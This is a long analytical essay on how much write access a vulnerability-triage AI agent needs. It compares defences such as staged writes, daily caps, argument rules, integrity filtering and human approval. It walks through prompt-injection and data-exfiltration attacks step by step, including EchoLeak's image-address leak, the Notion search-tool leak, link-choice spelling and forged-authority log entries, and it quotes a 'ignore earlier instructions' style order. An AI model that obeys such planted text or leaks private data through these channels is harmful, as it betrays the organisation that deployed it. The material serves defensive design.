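The argument is most serious when slow repairs leave machines open to attack. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploiting software flaws has overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's annual breach report. The latest report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. CyberScoop reported that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the US government's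 catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. His company, Qualys, analysed over a billion patching records for the report, but it also sells tools for managing vulnerabilities.

Attackers are getting faster, although the figures vary widely with the method. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, examined 495 flaws that the security company VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. The median flaw was added 80 days after publication, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck had evidence that 23.43% of the flaws were exploited on or before the day of publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. About 200 were exploited within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in each of the two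 previous years.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a far more alarming estimate for 2025, a mean time to exploit of minus seven days. On average, exploitation began a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant's figure is a mean counted from the patch's release, whereas Garrity's is a median counted from the record's publication. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero even when most flaws are exploited after the patch.

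On either measure, attackers exploit many flaws before a typical organisation has finished patching. Governments have shortened their deadlines in response. On 10 June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly, some within three days, and lets them defer lower-risk ones.

A better ranking still leaves the patching to staff who are already 43 days behind, and they may be unable to finish the list however well it is sorted. If an agent could patch the 140 machines with the flawed web server in one day instead of 43, it would remove 140 × 42 = 5,880 machine-days of exposure from a single flaw. Attackers used exploits to get in in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, whereas McKerchar says the best-known examples of prompt injection are still research demonstrations. An owner who withholds write access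 might therefore be accepting a large, measured risk from unpatched flaws to avoid a smaller risk from prompt injection that is harder to measure.

### Why analysis loses little

The argument from speed applies to only one of the five lost functions. The other four (recording findings, closing false alarms, merging duplicates and remembering decisions) may save staff time, but they don't patch machines. For the triage agent, the two hours of ticket work amount to 0.2% of a 43-day repair. Even if a change waits a full day for someone to make it, the delay is about 2% of the repair time. Most of the 43 days probably goes on steps that an agent with permission to close tickets wouldn't shorten, such as testing a patch and waiting for a time when a machine can restart.

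The agent can still help with speed by ranking, which needs no write access. Garrity found that VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, or 1.4 for every 100 records published, and that about 200 of them were exploited within a month of publication. That suggests attackers will exploit about 0.6% of new records within a month, or three of the triage agent's 500 a day. If the agent puts those three near the top, a person can handle their tickets in six minutes and leave the other 57 for later. Published records grew by 45% from the previous half-year, while exploited flaws grew by only 10%, so finding the few that matter is becoming a larger part of the work.

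Noyan's failure rates are also unlikely to apply to the triage agent. His software had to guess the right permissions for each new task, whereas the triage agent's owner can test one fixed set of permissions on records from past days.

Write access doesn't guarantee good repairs. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) tests agents that look after a live online service over a long period, including when someone has released a faulty change that passed basic checks. The agents can undo the change, adjust the settings or write a fix. The best agent scored 41.3 out of 100. An owner who gives such an agent write access to shorten outages may also get new outages from the agent's mistakes, even without an attacker.

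Separating diagnosis from repair doesn't seem to make agents worse at either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built a system for handling cloud faults in which one agent plans but can't run commands, a second can only read, and a third can make changes using only a fixed list of commands. The system solved 66.3% of 86 test tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. The researchers credit the separation, but their system also summarised long outputs and kept track of earlier findings, and they did not measure how much each part contributed. The result does show that an agent can do well when separate components handle reading and writing.

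Faster patching can't prevent attacks that begin before a patch exists, but a temporary measure, such as turning off the vulnerable feature, might. The triage agent can recommend the measure, and a person on duty can usually carry it out well within CISA's three days.

Some attacks move too fast for a person to act on an agent's report. Criminal groups often break into a network and then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time Mandiant measured between those two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher. Nobody can read a report and disconnect a machine in 22 seconds, so a read-only agent can't help stop the handover. Ordinary security software can disconnect a machine automatically when it detects a known pattern. If the owner also wants an agent's judgement to trigger that response, the agent must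 be able to request that one action from a separate component, without permission to make any other change.

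## Letting a separate component carry out needed writes

In a staged write, an agent requests a change instead of making it. The agent fills in a fixed form, such as "close ticket 1482 because no machine runs the product". A separate program checks the form against fixed rules and, if it passes, makes the change with a credential that the agent never holds. The gate in NetInjectBench applied the same principle to approved network changes. Planted text can still influence what the agent proposes, but it can't cause a change that the form has no field for or that the rules forbid.

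### One request through GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on GitHub Actions, the code-hosting site's automation service. A project's owner describes a task in ordinary language and lists the changes the agent may request. A compiler turns this into several jobs, each with its own permissions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't and would misuse the channels it has.

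Suppose a project has an agent that closes duplicate issues. A stranger files an issue with a hidden instruction to close the project's most serious bug report. From the descriptions in GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the request would go through five steps:

1. The agent's job starts with permission to read the project but not to change it. The agent reads the new issue and follows the planted instruction.
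2. The agent calls a tool for closing issues. The tool only adds a line to a file, and its reply confirms only that it has recorded the proposal.
3. The agent's job ends, and GitHub Actions stores the file for the later jobs.
4. A second model, also without write access, searches the proposals for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of the project's rules. If it finds any, the run stops.
5. A final job, which can write to issues but not to code, checks each proposal and carries out those that pass.

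GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the final job's checks. The job first confirms that each proposal has the right fields, then counts the proposals of each type. Next it cleans the text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites. It then checks that the proposal concerns a permitted project, resolves any references to other items, and finally makes the change. If a run exceeds its limit, the job rejects the whole batch instead of carrying out the first few proposals. By default, each run can close one issue, create one issue and add one comment.

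In this example, the stranger would fail even with the limit unused. Unless the owner permits any target, the final job acts only on the issue that started the run, whatever issue number the agent supplies. The stranger could at most close their own issue. An agent that searches a whole backlog needs permission to act on any target, so it loses this protection.

The second model is the least reliable part, because planted text may influence its verdict too, but the other checks don't depend on that verdict. Owners can also run the whole process in a preview mode that shows the proposed changes without making them. The triage agent's owner could do this for two weeks and compare the proposals with what staff did.

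### What staged writes cost

Staged writes add one job to each run, but the larger drawback is that no write takes effect until the agent has finished. SSW, a software consultancy, describes an agent that should open issues about outdated documentation and then propose fixes that link to them. The agent can't link to issues that don't exist yet, so SSW splits the work into two workflows, the first of which starts the second.

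GitHub now offers ways around some of these delays. An agent can give a planned issue a temporary name and use that name in later proposals. It can also make one proposal depend on another, so that the final job carries out the second only if the first succeeds. This works when the agent knows the steps in advance, but an agent that must see a result before choosing its next step still needs another run, which makes trial-and-error repair slow. If the second of two linked changes fails, the system doesn't roll back the first.

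The set of supported changes can also be too small. For Jira, a widely used ticket system, GitHub's built-in options let an agent propose new tickets, comments, labels and edits to a summary or description, but not a change of status. An owner whose 3,000 tickets are in Jira would have to write a program to close tickets, and a bug in it could do damage because the program has write access.

A proposal can also pass every check and still do harm. Aident's vendor guide *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack called GitLost, which Noma Security disclosed in July 2026. The attack used a public issue to steer an agent that could read private repositories and post a public comment. A single comment is within the default limit and is enough to leak a secret. GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate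 content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and regular review.

### A cap of 80 ticket changes a day

The triage agent's owner could write a small program, here called the applier, that makes ticket changes on the agent's behalf, up to a daily cap of 80. The agent normally proposes about 60 changes a day, so the cap leaves some room. Without a cap, an attacker in control of the agent could close all 3,000 open tickets in a day. With it, the attacker could close at most 80, or 2.7%. If each ticket covers one machine, at most 80 machines would miss that night's patches. If planted text manipulates the agent on 10% of days, as assumed earlier, the cap reduces the average number of tickets at risk from 300 a day to 8.

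The applier must keep its own daily count of writes. GitHub's limits apply to each run, so if anyone can start a run by filing an issue, 50 issues could lead to 50 closures even with a limit of one closure per run. A daily cap only slows a patient attacker. At 80 a day, closing 3,000 tickets would take 38 days, though staff would probably notice well before then.

The owner also has to decide what the applier does when it receives more than 80 proposals. An applier that followed GitHub's rule would reject them all, so on a Monday with 180 genuine changes, staff would spend six hours making them by hand. Carrying out only the first 80 would save some of that work, but an attacker could fill those 80 places with false closures. Rejecting the batch would let an attacker block every genuine change that day by planting text that causes 81 proposals. On an ordinary day, staff would then spend two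 hours making the changes by hand, whereas false closures leave machines unpatched, so rejecting the batch is safer. The owner can set a higher cap for Mondays in advance.

A cap limits how many changes the applier makes but doesn't ensure that they are correct. An attacker who wants to hide one flaw needs only one closure, which a cap of 80 allows just as a cap of 3,000 would. The cap also allows ordinary mistakes: if the agent gets 5% of its 60 daily changes wrong, the applier makes three wrong changes a day without any attacker.

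To catch wrong changes, the applier has to check the reason for each one. A proposal might look like this:

```json
{
  "action": "close_ticket",
  "ticket": 1482,
  "reason": "product_not_installed"
}
```

The reason must come from a fixed list, so the proposal can't include a message. The applier looks up ticket 1482 and searches the inventory itself for the product and version that staff entered there. It closes the ticket only if it finds no matching machines. It doesn't use the agent's search results or the vulnerability record, because planted text could have affected either.

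Suppose 40 of the 60 daily proposals give this reason, and the other 20 need judgement, such as deciding whether two tickets are duplicates. The applier can handle the 40, and a person spends 40 minutes on the rest instead of two hours on all 60. However, the check relies on the inventory, so if a scan missed a machine or a publisher renamed the product, the applier could close a ticket that should stay open. The owner can reduce this risk by blocking the applier from closing tickets about any flaw listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue.

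### Three other designs

Other designs restrict untrusted text at different points, so they also leave attackers different ways to interfere.

| Design | What planted text can still influence | Possible harm with the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| A model without tools reads the text for a model that has them | The values that the first model extracts | A search for the wrong product |
| The agent chooses from a closed list of actions | Which action it chooses, and the target | A false closure, if closing tickets is on the list |
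| Rules fix where each argument of a tool call must come from | Arguments that the rules leave open, and permissions added during the run | Closing the wrong ticket from a list of search results |

### A model without tools

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any harmful action. One of its six patterns, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model has tools but never sees that text. When the quarantined model extracts a value, ordinary software stores it under a label such as `$PRODUCT`. The privileged model works with the label, and the software substitutes the real value only when making the tool call.

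For the triage agent, the quarantined model would extract a product name from each vulnerability record, and the privileged model would request an inventory search for `$PRODUCT`. If a record contained an instruction to close every ticket, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model can't close tickets. Planted text could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong product, which would misplace the record in the ranking.

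A related pattern processes each document in a separate model call. If 500 calls each scored one document from 0 to 100, a planted document could change its own score but not the other 499. An attacker could still crowd the top of the ranking by publishing many documents that each scored 100.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate their patterns with ten case studies, such as an e-mail assistant and a software engineering agent. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) tested CaMeL, a system that extends the two-model design by having the privileged model write a program. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as banking while attackers plant instructions in tool results. With Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL. However, the agent completed only 43.1% of ordinary tasks with CaMeL, down from 66.3%, and took nearly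 13 times as long on a subset of 200 test cases. Li and colleagues were comparing CaMeL with their own system, so it would be useful for another team to confirm the slowdown and the drop in completed tasks.

### A closed list of actions

Some agents need to help stop an attack in progress. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built a security-monitoring agent that can request only six actions: block an internet address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a prepared script. The agent supplies the action and its target, and a management program checks that the target has the right form, such as that of an internet address, before inserting it into a command that developers wrote in advance. An attacker can therefore use text to influence the choice of action and target but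 can't supply a command.

The researchers staged three kinds of attack and sent the resulting 54 alerts to a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model, which proposed 41 actions.

| Staged attack | Alerts | Proposed actions | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 26 | 36 requests to block an address | Yes, all 36 |
| A program that gives the attacker remote control | 14 | 1 request to stop a process | Right action, wrong target |
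| Misuse of a valid account | 14 | 4 requests to block an address | No, the agent should have disabled the account |

None of the actions ran, because the researchers had set every one to require manual approval. They conclude that their system prevented both kinds of mistake from causing harm. This conclusion is convincing for the wrong target, because it had the wrong form and the management program would have rejected it. It is less convincing for the four requests to block an address, which were on the list and had valid targets. In automatic mode, the program would have carried them out and left the misused account active. The same rules would let a manipulated agent block an address that the organisation's customers use, so the owner needs a second list of addresses and machines that the agent can't act on.

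The paper also reports that the share of attacks detected rose from 25.0% to 94.5%, but that gain came from a separate filter on the model's input, so it isn't evidence for the closed list. Most of the attack texts were standard harmful requests placed inside log lines, not attacks designed to get past this filter.

The agent took 19 to 58 seconds to go from an alert to a proposed action, not counting any time for approval. That is much faster than a person but often too slow to stop the 22-second handovers that Mandiant measured, though the agent could still act before the second group finished its work.

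### Rules on the arguments of a call

An attacker can misuse a permitted tool by changing one argument. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill needs the payment tool, and the attacker only has to plant text that changes the account number. Li and colleagues designed ToolFence to check such details.

Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model turns the user's request into rules. This model sees only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools. The rules limit how often the agent can use each tool, and set one of three requirements for each argument:

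- The exact value must appear in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- The value must come from a named field in the output of a named tool, earlier in the same session.
- The agent may choose the value.

Ordinary software checks every call against these rules. If the user asked to pay $100 to BillPay, the software refuses a call that pays $100 to Mallory. If the agent needs a step that the rules don't cover, another model reviews the request and can add a permission.

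The table gives attackers' success rates with Qwen3-max as the agent's model.

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | No defence | ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0% |
| ASB | Instructions in tool results and stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread across many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% |

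ToolFence had the lowest or joint lowest attack rate in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues report. On AgentDojo, the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell by two percentage points, to 64.3%, and the agent took 1.63 times as long on the timed subset.

Checking the arguments accounted for much of the protection. In a test on ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing these checks raised the attack rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that adds permissions hardly affected security, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%. That was lower than the 40.1% with no defence, because rules written from an open-ended request often leave out a necessary step. The triage agent's task is fixed, so its owner could write the rules by hand, test them on past records, and do without a model that can add permissions.

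The AgentLAB attackers spread their instructions over several records until the harmful step looked necessary to the task, and the reviewing model sometimes approved overly broad permissions. This result is the most worrying one for vulnerability triage because someone who can publish one vulnerability record can usually publish several.

Rules about where a value came from also fail if the trusted source is wrong. In another test with 285 unauthorised calls, checking only the tool's name let through 89% of them. Adding checks on the source of each value, the stage of the task and the number of uses reduced this to five calls, or 1.75%. All five came from one task in which the user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. Stopping that payment would require checking the account independently, such as by phoning the landlord.

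### Permissions that shrink after reading

An agent can also start with wider permissions and lose some when it reads untrusted text, as Biba's low-water mark policy requires. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes rules that match Biba's strict policy, which forbids reading less trusted data or writing to more trusted data.

In practice, GitHub Agentic Workflows mainly restricts what an agent reads. The owner chooses one of four minimum levels, and software removes anything below that level before it reaches the model.

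| Setting | Whose text the agent can read |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Anyone's, but only after it has become part of the project |
| `approved` | Also that of owners, members and collaborators |
| `unapproved` | Also that of other contributors, including first-time ones |
| `none` | Everyone's, except users the owner has blocked |

The setting defaults to `approved` for public projects. The agent's permissions don't change during a run, so the owner has to match them to the setting. For example, GitHub advises owners who choose `none` not to apply the agent's output without review.

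GitHub enforces the write rule more strictly for stored memory. Under its specification, runs at each level save their notes separately. A run at a lower level can read notes from a higher one, but not the reverse. A run that reads strangers' text therefore can't leave a planted note for a run that reads only members' text.

Filtering works well for an agent that reviews code, but not for one whose job is to read strangers' reports. In GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026), from 1 April, two issue-triage workflows accounted for 54% and 18% of blocked reads. They tried to open the same community issues on every run. GitHub's *Example* of a maintenance agent lowers the setting to `unapproved` so the agent can see contributors' issues. The triage agent would need `none` to read vulnerability records.

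GitHub Next compares its approach to FIDES, a Microsoft research project that comes closer to shrinking permissions during a run. FIDES labels data by how much the agent can trust it. Once untrusted data enters the model's input, a policy can block tool calls that have serious consequences. To avoid losing permissions unnecessarily, FIDES can store an untrusted result under a name that the model uses without seeing the contents, much as in the two-model design.

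The triage agent could get some of the same benefit if, before opening any vulnerability records, it merged duplicates among tickets that contain only staff members' text. The launcher would then revoke the agent's write token and let the agent start reading the records. The launcher has to do this without waiting for the model to ask, because planted text could persuade the model not to ask. The next day's run could safely start with the token again, provided it loaded no notes from the day before.

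### Human approval

A person can also act as a gate. With GitHub's protected environments, the final job can't use its write credential until a named reviewer approves. The approval is only useful if the reviewer can judge the change, and the agent's own summary isn't enough for that, because planted text may have shaped it. Ordinary software should show the reviewer:

- the exact change, with the ticket number and the old and new values
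- the evidence, copied from its source, with outsiders' text clearly marked
- what other software will do next, such as which machines will miss tonight's patches
- how long staff will have to undo the change

The applier should then carry out exactly what the reviewer approved. If anything in the proposal changes afterwards, it needs a new approval.

*Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026) describes a preview feature that GitHub released on 23 July. The feature lets an agent attach a reason and a confidence level to a proposed issue change, and it sends low-confidence changes to a person. This should help with the agent's own mistakes, but it is a poor defence against planted text, which could make the agent report high confidence in a wrong change. The owner should decide which types of change need approval, whatever confidence the agent reports.

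Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Li and colleagues cite a March 2026 account by Anthropic, which found that users accept the vast majority of an agent's permission requests. A high approval rate means reviewers get little practice at refusing, though it doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were correct. In the test by Koutidis and colleagues, a reviewer would have seen 36 correct requests to block an address and four similar-looking ones where blocking was the wrong response.

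The triage agent's owner can measure how carefully staff review by adding one deliberately wrong proposal, about a dummy ticket, each day. If reviewers reject every one for 60 days, they probably miss fewer than 5% of mistakes of that kind. Review time is also informative, since someone who approves 60 changes in five minutes has averaged five seconds on each, too little time to read the evidence.

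For changes that staff can easily undo, a person can check a sample afterwards instead. Suppose the applier makes 60 changes in a day and a person checks 10 at random. If 6 of the 60 are false closures, the sample has a 68% chance of including at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 17%. Sampling will therefore usually catch widespread errors but miss a single targeted one, so a person should approve the closure of any ticket about a serious flaw before the applier makes it.

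### Choosing by reversibility and reach

The right control depends mainly on whether staff can undo a change and how much it can affect.

| Can staff undo it? | How far does it reach? | Example | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | One ticket | Add a label | A daily cap, with staff checking a sample |
| Yes | Many tickets | Lower the priority of every ticket about one product | A low cap, with a person approving larger batches |
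| Until the next round of patching | One machine | Close a patch ticket | A cap, and an applier that checks the reason or asks a person |
| Only partly, because of the interruption | One machine, urgently | Disconnect a machine under attack | A closed list, an hourly cap and a list of protected machines |
| No | Many machines or people outside the organisation | Change software on 20,000 machines, or e-mail customers | The agent recommends, and a person decides and acts |

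An owner can sometimes make a change easier to undo by delaying its effects. GitHub's protected environments can impose a waiting period before the final job runs. For the triage agent, the scheduling program could ignore any ticket closure less than 24 hours old. Staff would then have a day to notice and reverse a false closure before any machine missed a patch. A few machines would get unneeded patches, because the program would also ignore correct closures during that time.

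## Harm a read-only agent can still cause

Without write access, the triage agent can't close a ticket, but planted text could still make it leak the inventory and tickets it reads, or give a wrong ranking to the people who rely on it.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all of the following:

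- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- an outbound channel, meaning any way to send data outside the organisation

The triage agent needs the first two to do its job. Its searches show which flawed products the organisation runs, how many machines run them, and which patches are still pending, all of which would be very useful to an intruder.

Outbound channels are harder to recognise than write access because many of them look like reading. Willison calls them "almost limitless" and gives the examples of a request to a web service, an image that loads and a link that a user clicks. When a program requests a web page, it sends the page's address to a server. The address can contain data, which whoever runs the server can read in its log.

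Even a search tool can send data to an attacker. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on the agent in Notion, a service for notes and documents. The attacker hid instructions in a PDF for the agent to put the names and revenue of a company's clients in a web address, then look it up with the search tool. The tool accepted addresses as well as search terms, so the lookup sent the data to the attacker's server. An owner who checked only for write access would have approved that tool.

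### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at the security company Aim made it leak that material by sending a single e-mail. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an e-mail that covers many workplace topics. Its instructions seem to address the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's injection detector lets it through.
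2. The employee later asks Copilot about one of those topics, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and puts the most sensitive information it can find into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the information out.

The attack didn't require the employee to click on anything or Copilot to change any data. Microsoft had tried to block the last two steps by removing outside links from answers and letting the browser load images only from approved sites. The researchers found a link format that the first protection missed, and an approved Microsoft service that would forward a request to an outside server.

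Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia believes no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. His company sells protection for such systems, so it benefits from alarm about them, but *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral, also describes data theft through one e-mail from a sender with no account.

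Ravia considers EchoLeak a breach of least privilege because an outsider's e-mail directed the model to data the outsider had no right to see. As with Hardy's compiler, the attacker used a more privileged program's permissions, though in this case only its permission to read.

### Outbound channels that look closed

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a similar leak from May 2026 in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could e-mail its own user without approval. These e-mails went only to the user's inbox, but they could contain images from outside sites, so opening one could send out links that let an attacker download the user's files.

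Restricting which addresses an agent can visit helps, but attackers have found ways around several such restrictions. In January, Anthropic's Claude Cowork could connect only to approved sites, including Anthropic's own service. Researchers planted text that made the agent upload files to that service using the attacker's access key, so the files went to the attacker's account.

Anthropic's chat assistant had a stricter rule. It could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched, so it couldn't add stolen data to an address. In July, Ayush Paul showed that a site could offer the assistant one link for each letter and have it spell out the user's name by choosing links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the assistant's ability to follow links on fetched pages.

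An agent's choice among n links can carry up to log₂ n bits, so a choice among 26 links, one for each letter, can carry up to about 4.7 bits. Even the choice of whether to open a single link can carry one bit. Suppose the triage agent could open the reference links in vulnerability records without changing them. An attacker could publish 20 records about 20 products, with text that leads the agent to open a record's link only if the organisation runs that product. The visits to the attacker's site would reveal which of the 20 products the organisation has. The triage agent is therefore not permitted to open any links.

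In June, OpenAI released a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outbound requests. Willison approves of it because fixed rules enforce the limits, rather than a model that an attacker could mislead. OpenAI warns that planted text can still make an answer less accurate in this mode.

More resistant models also make leaks less likely. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test its coding agent in a mode that decides which commands to allow without asking the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, a small sample like the 129 for Opus 5, so the true success rate could be as high as about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that the mode could detect a malicious package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of running its tests.

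### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns the trifecta into a design rule. It draws on a similar rule for Google's Chromium browser as well as on Willison's post. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
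- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally".

If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

| Pair | Example | How Meta would restrict the third property |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | The user confirms every booking, and the agent visits only addresses supplied by trusted sources |
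| A and C | A research assistant that fills in forms on any website | Its browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins, and it sees little private data |
| B and C | A coding agent that changes internal systems | Software filters everything it reads by author |

Withholding write access removes only the first half of C. If the triage agent could still open web pages, it would have all three properties despite being read-only. Because its outbound channels are also closed, it has only A and B.

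Meta also allows an agent to change pairs during a session. The triage agent could first open reference links without access to the inventory. It would then permanently lose web access before the launcher lets it search the inventory. Text from those pages would remain in the model's input and could still distort the ranking, but the agent could not send the inventory data to the attacker.

Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that the rule treats A and C as a safe pair, even though an agent can do harm without private data. For example, an agent that reads public records and maintains a public list of recommended patches could recommend a malicious one. He admits that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

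Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and says it doesn't cover less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. For the triage agent, though, misinformation could be serious, because the agent could satisfy the rule and still rank a dangerous flaw last.

### Attacks that describe themselves as harmless

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested how planted text affects a model that has no tools and can only return text. GPT-4o mini, a small model, acted as a security analyst. It read log entries and either classified an entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

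The researchers generated 200 artificial log entries for each job, of which 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or attempts to inject database commands. To each of these 120 they added planted text, in a field that a real attacker could fill in. They tried four kinds of text:

- a direct order to ignore earlier instructions
- a forged statement from someone in authority, such as a security administrator who had already approved the activity
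- forged structure, such as a false end to the log followed by a verdict of "benign"
- an order disguised as encoded text

Combining the four kinds of text with three jobs and four levels of defence gave 48 conditions. The first level had no defence. The second put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The third also replaced suspicious phrases before the model saw them. The fourth kept the tags and restricted the final output to a fixed set of answers.

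Direct orders never succeeded in classification and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other jobs. The disguised orders never succeeded. Forged authority and forged structure succeeded much more often.

| Job and planted text | No defence | Tags | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: forged authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify: forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
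| Summarise: forged authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise: forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend: forged authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend: forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average over all four kinds of text and all jobs | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

In classification with no defence, forged authority led the model to call 82 of the 120 attacks benign. The direct orders never did, so the model could evidently recognise these attacks when nothing persuaded it otherwise.

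A summary counted as misled if it left out the attack, accepted the planted instruction or reached a benign verdict that the log contradicted. Forged structure misled 96% of undefended summaries, but none of them explicitly labeled the entry "benign", so a program that searched for that word would have missed them all. One summary described an obvious attack on a database as routine traffic.

The 11.8% average makes the strongest defence look better than it would be in practice, because half of the attacks it includes rarely work and an attacker would choose one that does. If the attacker picks the best text for each job, the average success rate is 68% with no defence, 26% with the phrase filter and 30% with fixed answers. The last two rates are too close to separate with 120 attacks per condition, so fixed answers may not be the better defence.

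Pandey and Bhujang tested a single model, already old in 2026, on artificial logs, and their attacks didn't adapt to its replies. Such results can become outdated quickly. Their simulated analyst, based on earlier research, predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but these orders hid none from the real model. Newer models may similarly have learned to ignore forged authority, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how a triage agent built today would perform.

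### False data without instructions

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested newer models with planted text that contains no instruction. A tool's results usually mix trustworthy fields with free text. For example, an e-mail service fills in the sender's address, but the sender writes the message. If the message imitates the format of the tool's results, the model may mistake part of it for a second e-mail from a trusted colleague. The agent then does what its user asked, but with false data.

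A model can accept a rough imitation of a structured data format that ordinary software, which reads such formats by strict rules, would reject. Choi and colleagues planted imitations of this kind in structured data and asked six models simple questions about it, such as who wrote the first comment. When the data was in JSON, a common format for tool results, Gemini 3 Pro gave the attacker's answer 31.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 43.3%. The rates for the two GPT and two Claude models fell in between.

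Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks on agents running GPT-5.2 in the AgentDojo benchmark, but false data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. A model's resistance to planted instructions is therefore poor evidence that it will resist false data.

| Defence | Attacks with false data that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
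| Progent's rules on tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, with strict tracking of where data came from | 0% | 36.5% |

A detector trained to find planted instructions flagged none of the 108 false-data attacks. Marking genuine fields with random codes was a low-overhead partial remedy, because an attacker can't predict the right code for a forged field. The codes failed mostly when the agent processed a whole list, such as by adding up payments, because it included the forged items anyway.

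The triage agent processes lists of records, so forged entries could affect it too. Text in one record's description might imitate a severity score, or imitate a separate record saying the vendor has withdrawn its warning. Ordinary software can limit the damage by filling in each score and machine count in the report directly from the database, not from the model's output. A reader would then see the real score even if the model had ranked the flaw by a forged one.

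An attacker can lie without imitating any format. For example, a malicious package maintainer could write that a flaw affects only an obsolete setting. This claim would be ordinary data in the correct field, so the agent would need another source to check it.

### Mistakes without an attacker

The agent can also misjudge records that nobody has tampered with. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested 15 models on tasks such as linking reports to known flaws and recommending patches. Eight were general models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and seven specialised in security.

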